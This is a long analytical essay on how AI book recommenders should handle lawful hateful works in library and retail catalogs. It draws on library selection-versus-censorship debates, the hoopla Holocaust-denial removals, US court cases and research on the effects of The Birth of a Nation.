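# Norms for AI systems that recommend lawful but hateful content from a catalog

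## Background: catalogs, AI recommendation and lawful hateful content

A catalog is the fixed set of books, films or recordings that a library, shop or streaming service holds or licenses. Readers, a term that here includes listeners and viewers, usually need help finding things in a catalog. An intermediary is any person or system that gives this help, such as a librarian, a search engine or an AI system that suggests what to read next. Some items in a large catalog express hatred of a group of people but are legal to sell, lend and read. The organizations that build and run AI recommenders have to decide, either explicitly or by leaving it to the software, what their systems do with these items.

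Several large services now have such a system. OverDrive, an American company that supplies libraries with e-books and audiobooks, added an AI recommender called Inspire Me to its library app, Libby, in August 2025. The company serves more than 87,000 libraries and schools in 115 countries, according to OverDrive's *Libby's New Discovery Tool Helps Patrons Explore Their Library's Digital Collection* (2025). The South Korean bookseller Kyobo launched Picks Agent on November 10, 2026, according to 박's *교보문고, 대화형 AI 도서 추천 서비스 'Picks 에이전트' 선보여* (2026). Picks Agent is a conversational agent that uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, to suggest books in dialogue and describe them in its own words. Often one organization, the developer, trains the model, and another, the operator, deploys it on a catalog. The operator may be a library, a shop or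 a vendor like OverDrive.

### From request to suggestion

A recommendation begins with a request. The system then retrieves candidates from the catalog, filters them by rule, orders the rest (reranking) and writes about the few items it shows. Products divide this work differently, and some merge steps.

Readers make a request in Inspire Me by choosing from the options it offers. According to OverDrive's *Introducing “Inspire Me”!*, they first choose fiction, nonfiction or one of the tags under which they have saved titles, and then an audience of adults, teens or kids. The app next offers characteristics such as "cozy" or "mythic", followed by ready-made prompts of six or seven words, such as "Magical creatures emerge from historical shadows", which the company calls inspirations. Readers cannot type their own requests, a limit that Engadget's *Libby is adding an AI book recommendation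 feature* attributed to a wish to avoid the pitfalls of a full chatbot.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, built a working book agent on a catalog of 5,495 e-books. For each book, they combined the title, authors, genres and description into one text and converted it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. The language model turned the conversation into a search query, the system converted the query into an embedding in the same way, and the search tool returned the five closest books. The search did not use the text of the books themselves.

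A retriever can also start from what a person has liked before. In a test on 6,924 films, Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation*, averaged the embeddings of the films a person liked, did the same for the films that person disliked, and scored every other film in the catalog:

score = (similarity to the liked films) − 0.5 × (similarity to the disliked films)

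The 250 highest-scoring films formed a pool, from which a language model chose and ranked ten. That pool included only 28.8% of the films that people in the test dialogues had accepted. A different retriever, which learns which films tend to be liked by the same people, included 48.6%. Switching to it improved the final ranking by 52% for one language model and 59% for another. Much of what a user can be shown therefore depends on retrieval, which happens before the language model chooses, and a norm that covers only the model's conduct would not apply to it.

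Filtering removes candidates by rule. OverDrive's announcements say Inspire Me gives priority to titles that are ready to borrow. In Tech Brew's *Why this library e-book app is turning to AI*, the company's chief executive, Steve Potash, went further, saying that the feature shows only available books and none from the New York Times bestseller list. One stated purpose is to make a library's rarely borrowed titles more visible. This helps most neglected books, but an obscure hateful work with no waiting list would also easily pass filters that exclude a popular novel.

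The reranker then selects which candidates reach the screen, and its selections can vary between identical requests. Kapetanovic and colleagues repeated identical requests at different "temperatures", a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's output. At a higher temperature, the most accurate model's lists varied slightly more, while its average accuracy barely changed. Lists from a weaker model, Llama-3.3-70B, went from nearly identical to mostly different. An operator who tries a request once and sees no objectionable title therefore learns little about what later readers will be shown.

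The written suggestion comes last. Inspire Me shows five titles, each with a short explanation of how the book matches the chosen prompt. A conversational agent can say much more. Salvi and colleagues found that a model instructed to promote certain books could nearly triple the rate at which people chose them, compared with ordinary search placement. An agent can also add warnings. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) reports 40,800 tests of six leading models on 400 books, half of which people had challenged in American libraries. The models declined to discuss the challenged titles in only 0.07% of cases, but they attached warnings to them 8 to 15 percentage points more often than to the others. The challenged list includes *Beloved* and *Gender Queer*, so the result applies to controversial books in general and provides little evidence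 about hateful ones.

All five titles that Inspire Me recommends come from the reader's own library. OverDrive's *Harnessing AI Responsibly* says the company leaves purchasing decisions to librarians, and Potash described the feature as a way to discover what "the library already vetted". But a librarian who buys a book judges only that it belongs in the collection, perhaps for a handful of students, not that it should be shown to everyone who opens the app. At launch, readers reached Inspire Me through an icon in the bottom menu; by May 2026 it sat prominently at the top of the home screen, according to WJLTA's *Protecting Privacy in Libraries as AI Adoption Accelerates* (2026). Potash also wants the service to cover film, magazines and newspapers eventually.

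### What counts as lawful hateful content

Lawful hateful content means works that express or encourage contempt for people because of race, religion, sex or a similar trait, and that are legal where a service offers them. Whether a work is hateful depends on how it treats its subject. A pamphlet that reprints Nazi posters with approval is hateful, but a history that reprints them to explain them is not. Many works of fiction are harder to classify.

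Whether hateful content is lawful depends on the country. Holocaust denial, the claim that the Nazi murder of Europe's Jews did not happen or is grossly exaggerated, is the standard example. The First Amendment protects it in the United States, where Nazi and antisemitic hate speech is also legal, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Holocaust Deniers and Public Misinformation*. Germany punishes public denial with up to five years in prison. Glaun (2021), in *Germany's Laws on Hate Speech, Nazi Propaganda & Holocaust Denial*, traces the explicit ban to 1994, when legislators expanded section 130 of the criminal code after an appeals court overturned the sentence a far-right politician had received for arranging a talk that dismissed the Auschwitz gassings as an invention. The section now also covers trivialization. The legal journal JUSTICE (2026) gives the claim that Auschwitz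 was a labor camp, not an extermination camp, as an example of denial.

What a country allows also changes over time, and can become stricter or looser. In 2022 German legislators extended section 130 to the denial and gross trivialization of other genocides and war crimes where it serves to stir up hatred or disturb the public peace, as DW reported. Glaun recounts that Germany banned the video game *Wolfenstein 3D* in 1998 for its swastikas and reversed course in 2018, when the government accepted that games could qualify for the exception for artistic works. A vendor with one worldwide catalog therefore needs to check whether a work is lawful in each country, and to check again as the rules change.

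For a vocabulary that works across borders, the most useful source is the Rabat Plan of Action. The UN human rights office held expert workshops in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago in 2011, and a closing meeting in Rabat, Morocco, adopted the plan on October 5, 2012. OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) puts the number of experts at 45. Their subject was a treaty duty, in article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. In the United Nations text of the plan they ask states to keep three classes of expression apart:

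- expression that constitutes a criminal offense;
- expression that is not criminal but may justify a civil suit or administrative sanctions;
- expression that attracts no sanction but still gives cause for worry about tolerance, civility and respect for other people's rights.

Lawful hateful content belongs in the last class. A book of Holocaust denial falls in that class in Ohio, but distributing the same book in Bavaria is a crime.

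The experts set a high threshold for treating expression as criminal. They proposed that courts weigh the context, the speaker's standing, the intent, the content and form, the extent of the communication and the likelihood of harm. Intent and extent bear on catalogs. On intent, they observed that article 20 concerns advocacy and incitement "rather than the mere distribution or circulation of material", and that negligence or recklessness is not enough. On extent, they would have courts ask how large the audience is and whether a work circulates in a restricted setting or among the general public. A recommender can change how widely a work circulates without changing the work. But these tests identify crimes and do not decide what to do with lawful works. For lawful hateful expression, the experts looked to education, dialogue between communities and public figures who speak out. These measures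 give a library or bookseller no rule for handling such works.

### Six acts

"Recommending" covers several things an intermediary can do with an item, and people who disagree about hateful books often have different ones in mind. The table lists them in order of how involved the intermediary is.

| Act | What the reader has done | What the intermediary contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the item | Nothing yet | A decision to buy or license it, and to keep it |
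| Returning it to a search by title | Named the work | A true answer about the catalog |
| Listing it under a topic | Named a subject | A judgment about what the work concerns |
| Suggesting it on request | Described a taste or a need | A choice of this item over others |
| Suggesting it unasked | Asked for nothing like it | The choice, and the occasion for it |
| Arguing for it | Any of these | Wording meant to make the reader choose it |

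An intermediary can also refuse to do any of these things. For example, it can decline to hold an item, hide it from a title search or leave it out of a topic list. Librarians have long disputed when such refusals become censorship rather than selection.

German law names several of the same acts, for material that is criminal there. An older English translation of section 130 in CJAD's *Incitement* covers anyone who "stocks, offers, announces, commends" hateful material to make it accessible to others, and sets the same maximum penalty of three years for each act. An operator does not have to treat these acts alike when the content is lawful. It can stock a book without ever suggesting it, or suggest it on request without praising it.

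The order reflects involvement, not harm. A search by title might help someone who already intends harm, while thousands of people may scroll past a cover on a home screen without looking at it. The boundaries between these acts are also unclear in practice. A reader who taps one of Inspire Me's prompts is making a request that the app worded, so the five titles fall between requested and unrequested suggestions. A sentence explaining why a book fits can be a neutral description, but two or three warmer adjectives turn it into advocacy, meaning an attempt to get the reader to choose the book. (The Rabat experts used "advocacy" differently, to mean the intention to promote hatred publicly.) A conversational agent may perform three or four of these acts in a single reply.

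### One novel and five readers

Suppose a public library runs a conversational agent on its e-book catalog. The catalog includes *The Last Clean Valley*, a novel invented for this example. It is a competent thriller about a farming district that drives out an ethnic minority, and it promotes contempt for that minority throughout. It portrays them as liars and parasites, shows the hero to be right about them, and presents their removal as a happy ending. The book doesn't call for any particular crime and is lawful where the library is located. The publisher's description mentions a valley under threat and a man who will defend it. Few people borrow the book, so a copy is nearly always available. Five adults use the agent on the same day.

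The first patron types the title and asks whether the library has it, without giving a reason. The agent can say yes and offer the loan, add a remark about the contents, or act as though the library did not have the book.

A graduate student studying how popular fiction has prepared people to despise their neighbors asks for examples. He needs works that express this contempt, so a system that hides hateful works from topic searches would hide what he is looking for. The agent has only his word that this is research.

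The third reader has finished *The Last Clean Valley*, calls it the best thing she has read in years, and wants more like it. She may have loved its pace and mountain setting, or its message, and her request fits either. A retriever that works from liked titles will look for the book's nearest neighbors, which may well include other books with the same message if the catalog holds any.

Another man asks for any thriller to read on a train journey. The novel matches on genre and availability, and nothing in its publisher's description would lead the retriever to exclude it. The man has not asked for anything resembling an argument against an ethnic group, and he may belong to the group himself.

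The last reader doesn't ask for a recommendation. She opens the app to renew a loan, and the agent fills the home screen's five cover slots before she types anything. It chooses from titles that are free to borrow and that few people have found, including *The Last Clean Valley*.

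## Deciding what the catalog holds: selection and censorship

Any of those five readers can come across *The Last Clean Valley* only because the library bought it, or licensed a package that included it, and has not removed it since. Librarians use "selection" to mean choosing what enters a collection, and "censorship" to mean removing or withholding a work out of disapproval of its ideas. A patron who looks for a book and does not find it usually cannot tell whether it was censored or simply not selected. American librarians have argued since the 1950s about whether the difference is real.

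### Asheim's distinction

In September 1953, Lester Asheim, a library scholar who taught at the University of Chicago, gave the standard defense of the difference between selection and censorship in *Not Censorship But Selection*. He set aside books that the law forbids, because librarians have no decision to make about those, and focused on lawful books that libraries leave off the shelf. Lawful hateful content falls in this group.

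His example was James Joyce's *Ulysses*. A patron may be unable to borrow it because customs officers stopped it at the border, a local pressure group forced it off the shelves, or the librarian decided not to buy it. The patron goes without the book in every case, so the librarian needs a reason for claiming to be different from the customs officers and the pressure group.

Asheim thought it was too weak a distinction between selection and censorship to say that a librarian controls only one institution and leaves patrons free to look elsewhere. In many towns the library was the only real source of books, so its refusal worked as a ban on the whole community. Also, if reach were the test, a small-town library that passed over an expensive scholarly book would be censoring, while a large city library that rejected a book of minority political opinion would not. He suspected that most people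 would say the reverse.

He did not accept limited money and space as a full explanation either. He granted that no library can own every book or make all its books equally easy to reach. But librarians also apply standards, and would refuse some books even with unlimited funds. The standards he discussed were the author's sincerity, literary quality, the likely effect on readers and the customs of the community. Censors appeal to all of these too. These standards are also easy to bend, since people tend to think a writer who shares their views is sincere and writes well.

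For Asheim, the remaining difference is in how people apply the standards. The selector looks for reasons to keep a book, while the censor looks for reasons to reject it and will always find enough, because nearly every book has flaws. The selector judges the whole work on its contents rather than on isolated passages or the author's politics, religion or marriage, as the censor does. The selector asks how a rational, intelligent adult would respond, while the censor worries about "the weak, the warped, and the irrational". The selector also presumes in favor of free thought and trusts readers to judge for themselves.

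This argument is a strong defense of *Beloved* against a complaint about one page. It is a weaker defense of *The Last Clean Valley*, because contempt runs through the plot, and a librarian judging the whole novel would also consider that contempt. One selector might buy the novel for its pace or for students of propaganda, another might decline it, and both could be acting as Asheim wanted.

Asheim returned to the subject in 1983. By then, groups such as the Moral Majority, a conservative Christian organization, had moved from demanding that libraries remove books to demanding that they add approved ones, in numbers that would have skewed whole collections. He answered that librarians select for the entire community, that no part of it may obstruct the rights of another, and that the best response to a problem of access is to add ideas. He defined the librarian's responsibility as "the defense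 of access to ideas" (quoted in Osburn, 1990, *Impact of Collection Management Practices on Intellectual Freedom*). His reappraisal matters for digital catalogs because he recognized that additions, as well as removals, can distort a collection.

### Motives are hard to check

Asheim's case for distinguishing selection from censorship rests entirely on motive. He compared the selector to a surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life, and the censor to a sadist who amputates for pleasure. The patient loses the leg either way, but he thought the patient knows the difference. A patient can at least ask to see the diagnosis, while a library patron sees only a search that returns nothing. Asheim conceded that people claim good motives they do not have, and that the only remedy is to compare what they say with what they do.

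Marjorie Fiske, a sociologist at Berkeley, made that comparison in California between 1956 and 1958. *The Fiske Report* (2010), published by In the Library with the Lead Pipe, recounts that her team conducted 204 interviews with school, city and county librarians and school administrators in 26 communities. Close to half of the librarians said they believed unequivocally in the freedom to read. Yet nearly two-thirds of those with a say in buying described rejecting books because the book or its author was controversial, and nearly one-fifth habitually avoided such books. They said that materials had to be "suitable", "appropriate" or in good taste, and seldom spoke of censorship.

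By Asheim's own rule, much of this was censorship. He wrote that a librarian who rejects a book to avoid expected trouble judges it by "devotion to three square meals a day" and ignores its merits. Fiske's figures cover one state shortly after Senator McCarthy's campaign against suspected communists, and they depend on what librarians were willing to admit. Later studies had similar results. Charles Busha surveyed librarians in the Midwest in 1972 and found that they readily endorsed intellectual freedom but often did not feel strong enough to defend it under pressure. Ken Coley reported in 2002 that more than 80% of the Texas public high schools he studied showed signs of self-censorship, although a school may also lack a book because its budget is small.

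Fiske also found that 82% of the circulating libraries restricted some materials they owned. Staff moved the books to the librarian's office, put them on reserve so that patrons had to ask for them by name, or kept them under the front desk. The books stayed in the collection, but in practice only people who already knew about them could get them. An AI system can produce the same result if it mentions a book only when a user searches for its title.

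Librarians with professional training were more willing to ignore controversy, but those with long service were more restrictive than newcomers. Asheim, who reviewed the study, suggested that either library schools had improved or the veterans had given up after years without support from their communities and superiors.

Fiske's study gives good reason to distrust a profession's account of its own motives and to look instead at records that outsiders can check. It does not refute the distinction between selection and censorship, because Fiske needed that distinction to call what she found self-censorship. Osburn showed how hard the distinction is to draw. He listed the usual criteria for selection, such as author, publisher, treatment and national origin, and observed that a list of possible grounds for censorship would look the same. He recommended written policies, reasoning that they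 make the librarian accountable for applying the policy as a whole.

### The Library Bill of Rights and the Freedom to Read

The American Library Association, the main professional body for US librarians, adopted its first Library Bill of Rights in 1939 and a stronger version in 1948. The 1948 text committed libraries to challenge censorship by "volunteer arbiters of morals or political opinion". Under later wording, libraries should provide materials presenting all points of view on current and historical issues, and not exclude or remove them because of partisan or doctrinal disapproval.

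The association issued the Freedom to Read Statement with the American Book Publishers Council in 1953. Its signatories asked publishers and librarians to make available the widest diversity of views, including views that most people dislike. Szydlowski (2022), in *Intellectual Freedom and Social Justice, Together Again*, quotes them as admitting that ideas can be dangerous but concluding that suppressing ideas is fatal to a democracy. They also gave librarians a duty to supply books that enrich thought, on the principle that "the answer to a bad book is a good one".

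Neither text is law. According to a history of the association that *In the Library with the Lead Pipe* quotes, a librarian under attack could count on moral force and little else. The texts also don't settle what to do with a book of Holocaust denial. "All points of view" might include it, but denial is also a false claim about events, and a library with limited shelves can meet that standard without buying every title. The texts are clearest about removal. A librarian breaches them by removing a book because its ideas are offensive, but probably not by spending the money on a better book in the first place. Neither text requires a librarian to suggest a book to anyone.

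### The dispute over neutrality

Many librarians read these commitments as a promise of neutrality. In a 1983 statement that Osburn quotes, the association described an ideal that "promotes no causes, furthers no movements, and favors no viewpoints". Defenders of this ideal appeal partly to fairness and partly to precedent. They argue that if a librarian may drop a book because it is hateful, then someone may drop books for their views, and the next person with that power may hate different books. David Berninghausen, a library educator, argued in 1972 that the association would undermine the Library Bill of Rights if it took sides on social questions outside librarianship, and the dispute that followed is still named after him.

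Szydlowski replies that the founding texts were never neutral. He compares them with *The Vital Center*, a 1949 book by the historian Arthur M. Schlesinger Jr., and finds that both express an activist centrism opposed to fascism and communism. Schlesinger considered racial discrimination as serious a threat to liberty as censorship, and some librarians in the 1950s and early 1960s opposed segregation in the name of intellectual freedom. A segregated library that turned away Black readers denied them the freedom to read, however varied its collection. Szydlowski argues that treating freedom and justice as competing values leads librarians to underestimate threats to the intellectual freedom of marginalized people.

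Other critics go further and say that equal treatment of all views favors those who already have power. Alison Macrina, who directs the nonprofit Library Freedom Project, took this position in Library Journal's *Holocaust Denial Materials and Other Fascist Content Removed from Library Ebook Platforms*. "My view of free speech has an analysis of power in it," she said, and she named queer people, Black people and other people of color as those really at risk of being silenced. The association has moved some way toward the critics. In 2021 it added to its code of ethics a commitment to confront inequity and oppression and to advance racial and social justice, as the Boston broadcaster GBH reported.

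Defenders respond well to the argument from power by pointing out that power changes hands. At a conference in 1953, academic librarians broadly agreed that a university library should represent the advocacy of communism, even as loyalty investigators were searching for communists. A rule that let librarians exclude dangerous doctrines would have been used first against the left. But the critics are right that a neutral rule can rest on choices that are not neutral. Coyle observed in *Libraries and Censorship* that libraries rarely carry skinhead literature partly because their standard suppliers do not offer it. Librarians could promise to consider every point of view while publishers and wholesalers kept most hateful works from reaching them.

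Even without that problem, the ideal is hard to apply. Osburn distinguished two versions of it that librarians often conflate. A collection is diverse if it contains many views, and balanced if it represents them in some fair proportion. Almost any book adds diversity, so pursuing diversity never gives a librarian a reason to stop adding books, while balance requires a judgment about proportion that nobody can make neutrally. Knox (2014) also found a tension in how librarians talk about reading. They say it is good for people, but they defend collecting all sides by saying that nobody can know how a given book will affect a given reader. If books can reliably improve people, some could presumably make them worse.

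British librarians faced a version of the dispute in 2007, when a report called *Hate on the State* accused public libraries of stocking Islamist extremist literature. McMenemy (2008), in *Selection and censorship*, judged that the report's questions about balance and censorship deserved a long debate within the profession. Librarians had chosen those books, whereas the next large dispute concerned books that, as far as anyone could establish, no librarian had selected.

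### Holocaust denial on hoopla

Hoopla is a digital lending service owned by the Ohio company Midwest Tape. According to Vice, more than 8,500 public libraries in four countries offered it by 2022. OverDrive lets a library license e-books one at a time, whereas Hoopla sold access to a whole catalog, and the library paid each time a patron borrowed something, up to $4.99 for an e-book. Hoopla's founder, Jeff Jankowski, said that it carried more than a million titles. This suited libraries that could not afford to buy a wide range of titles, and patrons did not have to join waiting lists.

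In late January 2022, Jason Homer, director of the public library in Worcester, Massachusetts, began looking through what hoopla offered his patrons. Over the following weeks, he and other librarians found a sympathetic biography of Hitler, *The Hoax of the Twentieth Century*, *Debating the Holocaust*, and a new English translation of *A New Nobility of Blood and Soil* by Richard Walther Darré, who had run the SS Race and Settlement Main Office. Some came from Antelope Hill, a publisher listed as a hate group by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American group that monitors extremism. The books appeared in search results alongside ordinary nonfiction, with no indication of what they were.

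On February 22, the Library Freedom Project and Library Futures, another advocacy group, published a joint statement demanding a full account of how the companies had chosen these titles and more openness about selection from then on (Price, 2022, *Library Freedom Project Calls on OverDrive, Hoopla to Deplatform Holocaust Denial Materials*). They also said the books did not belong in a popular public library collection.

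Hoopla removed the titles within 48 hours. Jankowski explained himself in a letter that Flury (2022) forwarded to Michigan librarians in *A message from Jeff Jankowski*. The books came from five of hoopla's more than 18,000 publishers, had arrived within the past year, and had passed checks by people and software. Jankowski called them inaccurate propaganda and had no regrets about removing them. He also warned in the letter against "a culture of censorship" and reminded libraries that they could block titles themselves. He was more candid with Library Journal, saying that some titles had come through an aggregator, a firm that bundles the lists of many publishers, and that hoopla had not realized it was carrying them.

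OverDrive had offered Darré's book in its Marketplace, where librarians choose what to license. Potash, the chief executive, said that no library had bought it, so no patron had seen it. He added that such texts have proper uses in the study of propaganda and the Holocaust, and noted that the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organization, collects antisemitic material. OverDrive would not have removed the book under its own policy, and Potash believed that the supplier, Ingram, had withdrawn it. He connected this position to the challenges school libraries were then facing, and said OverDrive would refuse just as firmly if people pressed it to remove books about gender identity or racial history.

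Callan Bignoli, a library director and member of the Library Freedom Project, disagreed that librarians should keep quiet about Nazi books to avoid helping people who wanted to ban other books. The far right was already targeting libraries, she said, and silence would only discourage librarians from objecting. Her argument addresses the tactical worry, but not Potash's point about precedent. His defense does hold for the act he was defending, because offering a book to professional buyers differs from showing it to the public, and a historian's library may have good reason to buy Darré.

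Six months after the joint statement, nine signatories, including Macrina, Bignoli and Homer, wrote in a Library Journal opinion piece (2022) that they still found books on hoopla promoting conversion therapy and false claims about COVID-19. The company replied that it had removed two of their examples in January. According to the signatories, hoopla's representatives had cited the Library Bill of Rights and called further removals censorship, then offered to push objectionable titles lower in search results. The signatories did not think any public library should circulate the books, wherever they ranked. They also said that one library had to report and remove more than 40 Antelope Hill titles by hand.

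Deborah Caldwell-Stone, who directs the American Library Association's Office for Intellectual Freedom, told GBH that vendors and libraries partly shared responsibility. She said vendors should give libraries the tools to curate, and each library should check that its services fit its written policies. The signatories had heard from hoopla that it would add tens of thousands of titles a month, more than any library's staff could check. A library in Innisfil, Ontario, canceled the service. Its manager believed that the Antelope Hill books probably broke Canada's law against hate propaganda, and hoopla could not promise that such books would not return.

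Two years later, Library Futures' *Hoopla's Content Problem* (2024) followed up by comparing a search for "homosexuality" on hoopla with the same search on WorldCat, a database of records from thousands of libraries. WorldCat's first result was a collection of essays from several positions. Hoopla returned a page of titles such as *Homosexuality Reframed: Growth Beyond Gay*. A single self-publishing firm, BookBaby, accounted for more than 28,000 of hoopla's titles. The comparison rests on a few searches that campaigners chose and doesn't measure how many patrons borrowed the books, but it shows what a patron with an ordinary question would have seen first. Library Futures said it was not asking for censorship, since hoopla could offer what it liked and libraries could select what suited them, "but the key word is select".

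On Asheim's account, it is doubtful that anyone selected these books. Selection requires a person to look for value in a work, and nobody at hoopla seems to have done that for *The Hoax of the Twentieth Century*. The checks Jankowski described were designed to find reasons to exclude a title, and anything they didn't catch was let in. This is the censor's procedure, applied carelessly, and it admitted books that no one had made a case for. The libraries did make a decision when they subscribed to a catalog they hadn't read, and Osburn had warned in 1990 that deciding not to decide is still a decision. But they chose a service without judging any of the titles in it.

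This weakens the charge that hoopla's removals were censorship but doesn't refute it. The company acted within two days, under public pressure, and partly because the books were hateful, all of which would have made Asheim suspicious. But it also gave a reason he would have accepted, that the books were false, and it was judging them for the first time rather than reversing an earlier decision. The episode matters for AI recommenders because Potash's assurance that Inspire Me suggests only what "the library already vetted" would mean very little in a catalog that arrives in bulk, though it makes sense where librarians license titles one by one.

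### Motive in the courts

American judges have had the same argument about public institutions, starting with schools. In 1976 the school board of Island Trees, New York, ordered nine books out of its school libraries, among them *Slaughterhouse-Five* and *Black Boy*. The board called them anti-American, anti-Christian, antisemitic and "just plain filthy". Students sued, and in *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982) five Supreme Court justices let their claim go forward, but no opinion won a majority. Justice William Brennan, writing for the largest group of those five, said that a board may remove books because they are vulgar or educationally unsuitable, but not if its decisive reason is to deny students access to ideas it dislikes.

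This legal test applies Asheim's distinction and has the same weakness. A board that wants to suppress an idea can call the book unsuitable or hateful, as the Island Trees board did. Brennan also limited the test to removals and left boards free to decide what to buy, so most of the avoidance that Fiske recorded would have passed it. Weissbord and McGreal (1990) objected that this limit rewards the efficient censor, who never acquires the offending book and so attracts no opposition.

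The test is hard to apply to e-books, because a library may gain or lose thousands of titles through a contract without deciding on any one of them. In *Book Banning Goes Digital*, Ferri (2024) argued that e-book services raise new problems for courts. She read the existing rule as requiring public libraries to keep restrictions reasonable and viewpoint-neutral, while giving schools somewhat more latitude.

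A year later one federal appeals court abandoned that rule. Officials in Llano County, Texas, had removed 17 books, including some about race and gender, from the public library after complaints, and seven residents sued. A trial judge ordered the books back in 2023. On May 23, 2025, the full Fifth Circuit reversed that order by 10 votes to 7 in *Little v. Llano County*, according to Particle.news' *Supreme Court Leaves 5th Circuit Ruling Intact in Texas Library Book-Removal Case*. The judges held that the right to receive information does not oblige a government to supply particular books. They also held that a library's collection, curation and presentation of other people's works is the government's own speech, as Cahill's *Fifth Circuit Holds That Government Speech Doctrine Applies to Public Library Book* (2025) explains. On that view the officials' motive is irrelevant, because the First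 Amendment does not require a government to be neutral in its own speech.

Illinois Lawyer Now's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal in Library Book Removal Case* (2025) reports that the majority also denied that the county had banned anything, since patrons could still buy the books in a shop or online. Asheim considered and rejected this argument in 1953. Online bookshops make it stronger now, at least for patrons who can afford the books. The dissenting judges held that the First Amendment does protect access to ideas in a public library. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), the residents told the Supreme Court that the ruling would shield flagrant viewpoint discrimination.

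The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on December 8, 2025, without giving reasons. The ruling therefore binds Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, according to Publishers Weekly's *Supreme Court Denies Petition to Hear Little v. Llano County* (2025). Other courts have disagreed. In a case about Iowa's school libraries, the Eighth Circuit had already refused to treat such removals as government speech. Jensen's *The Blueprint of Censorship In 2026 Is Florida, Right Now* (2025) describes how a federal judge in Florida ruled for publishers and authors in August 2025, and how the state's appeal relied heavily on *Llano*. By August 2026, Jensen expected the Supreme Court to take up a censorship case before long (*The Court Case in Oregon That Could Have Book Censorship Repercussions*, 2026).

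Where *Llano* applies, a county could remove every book that denies the Holocaust from its library, or every book that refutes such denial, and patrons could not challenge either choice as a violation of free speech. This reasoning is harder to apply when nobody chose the individual books. If curation is the government's speech, a county that subscribed to hoopla in 2022 was speaking through Antelope Hill's list without knowing it. The First Amendment restrains governments rather than private companies, so neither *Pico* nor *Llano* limits what a bookseller's or vendor's recommender may leave out.

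### Whether five titles are a selection

A system that picks five titles from a catalog of thousands leaves almost everything out, but that alone is not censorship. Asheim remarked that books cannot all stand in the same place on the shelves, and the same limit applies to a screen. A library's list of recommended websites is a closer precedent. In 2002 Pinnell-Stevens, in *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*, compared such lists to the printed reading lists that librarians had always made, and counted them as selection. She counted filtering software as censorship because its purpose was to keep people from objectionable material and its makers did not reveal what they blocked, so no librarian could review the decisions.

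A recommender can resemble a selector or a censor. A reranker that scores books by how well they suit a request is closer to the selector, because a high score is a reason to include a book. But Asheim expected the selector to know the whole book, and an agent like the one Salvi and colleagues built never searches the text. Such a system would recommend *The Last Clean Valley* to the man on the train without assessing the book's merits or faults, much as hoopla's catalog did with Darré.

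The software has no motive, so Asheim's question applies to the people who configure it. They are in one respect easier to check than Fiske's librarians, because a library board can read and dispute a written instruction to leave hateful works out of home-screen suggestions. But a tendency the model learned in training leaves no such record, and the operator may not know it exists.

An operator who writes that instruction is looking for a fault, as Asheim's censor does, and trying to spare readers from something. But the woman renewing her loan has not asked for a thriller, the agent has to choose five books anyway, and anyone can still find the novel by searching. Leaving it out withholds nothing from her, just as a librarian withholds nothing by leaving it off a display table. Telling the first patron that the library does not own the novel is different, because it keeps him from a book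 that the library holds and that he has asked for by name. Omitting it when the graduate student asks for examples of its kind is close to keeping a book under the front desk, where patrons can borrow it only if they already know it is there.

Asheim distrusted excluding books for their supposed effects, partly because in 1953 there were no solid studies of what reading does to people. He admitted that there was even less evidence that books are harmless. An operator who keeps hateful works off the home screen to prevent harm is also predicting their effects, so the case for the rule depends on how strong the evidence for that prediction is.

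## What harm wider exposure to hateful works can do

People who want to limit the reach of hateful works usually worry about one of three harms. Readers may become more prejudiced or more violent. Members of the group that a work attacks may lose the assurance that other people accept them as equals. The library or shop may become complicit by recommending the work. Researchers have measured effects on audiences since the 1930s. The claims about equal standing and complicity depend more on argument, although there is some evidence for and against them too.

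### One film and its audiences

The best-documented case is D. W. Griffith's film *The Birth of a Nation* (1915), which portrays Black Americans as predators and makes heroes of the Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist group that had dissolved in the 1870s. About 10 million Americans saw it in two years. Like *The Last Clean Valley*, it was skilled popular entertainment with uninformative publicity. The newspaper advertisements promoted its 3,000 horses and did not mention race.

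In his paper *The Birth of a Nation* (2023), the economist Desmond Ang used the gradual release of the film of the same name to estimate its effects. Screenings needed an orchestra and special equipment, so distributors took the film from town to town for nearly five years. The film reached some counties early, some late and most not at all. Ang found screenings in 621 counties and compared the months before and after the film arrived in each.

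Lynchings rose to about four times their usual rate in the month after the film arrived. If the film had no effect, a rise that large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. Race riots rose by a similar factor, but that result could easily be chance (p = 0.30). Both lynchings and riots were rare. Ang's estimate amounts to three or four extra lynchings across all the screening counties in that month, and only 15 of those counties had a lynching or riot in the following year. When he assigned false arrival dates at random 500 times, only two trials produced a larger rise in lynchings than the real dates did. No similar rise followed the arrival of *Mickey*, a hugely popular comedy of 1918.

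Ang's other main result concerns the Klan. William Simmons refounded it in Georgia in late 1915 and placed recruitment advertisements beside the film's showtimes. By 1930, 56% of the counties that had screened the film had a Klan chapter, compared with 25% of the others. The two groups also differed in other ways, so Ang compared counties that already had a theater in 1914 with those that did not. A theater made a screening possible but, he argues, had no other connection with the later Klan. From this comparison, he estimates that a screening raised the chance of a chapter by 66 percentage points.

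That figure is twice the raw gap, which Ang attributes to missing some screenings and to distributors favoring affluent towns, where the Klan recruited poorly. In *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"*, Kaestner (2023) rejected the whole analysis as "ill-conceived and poorly executed" and argued that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise and fall. The timing somewhat supports these doubts. Ang's data include only five chapters before the end of 1919, when the tour finished, and more than a thousand by 1925, after the Klan had set up a recruiting department.

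The governor of Kansas banned *The Birth of a Nation*, and having a theater in 1914 did not predict a later Klan chapter there, which supports Ang's method of using theater locations to estimate the film's effect. But Klan membership was 50 to 100% higher in Kansas than in neighboring Nebraska and Missouri, so the ban did not keep the Klan out of the state. The film certainly supplied the new Klan's rituals, since the Klan burns crosses in the film and the original Klan never did, but it is less certain how many people joined because of it.

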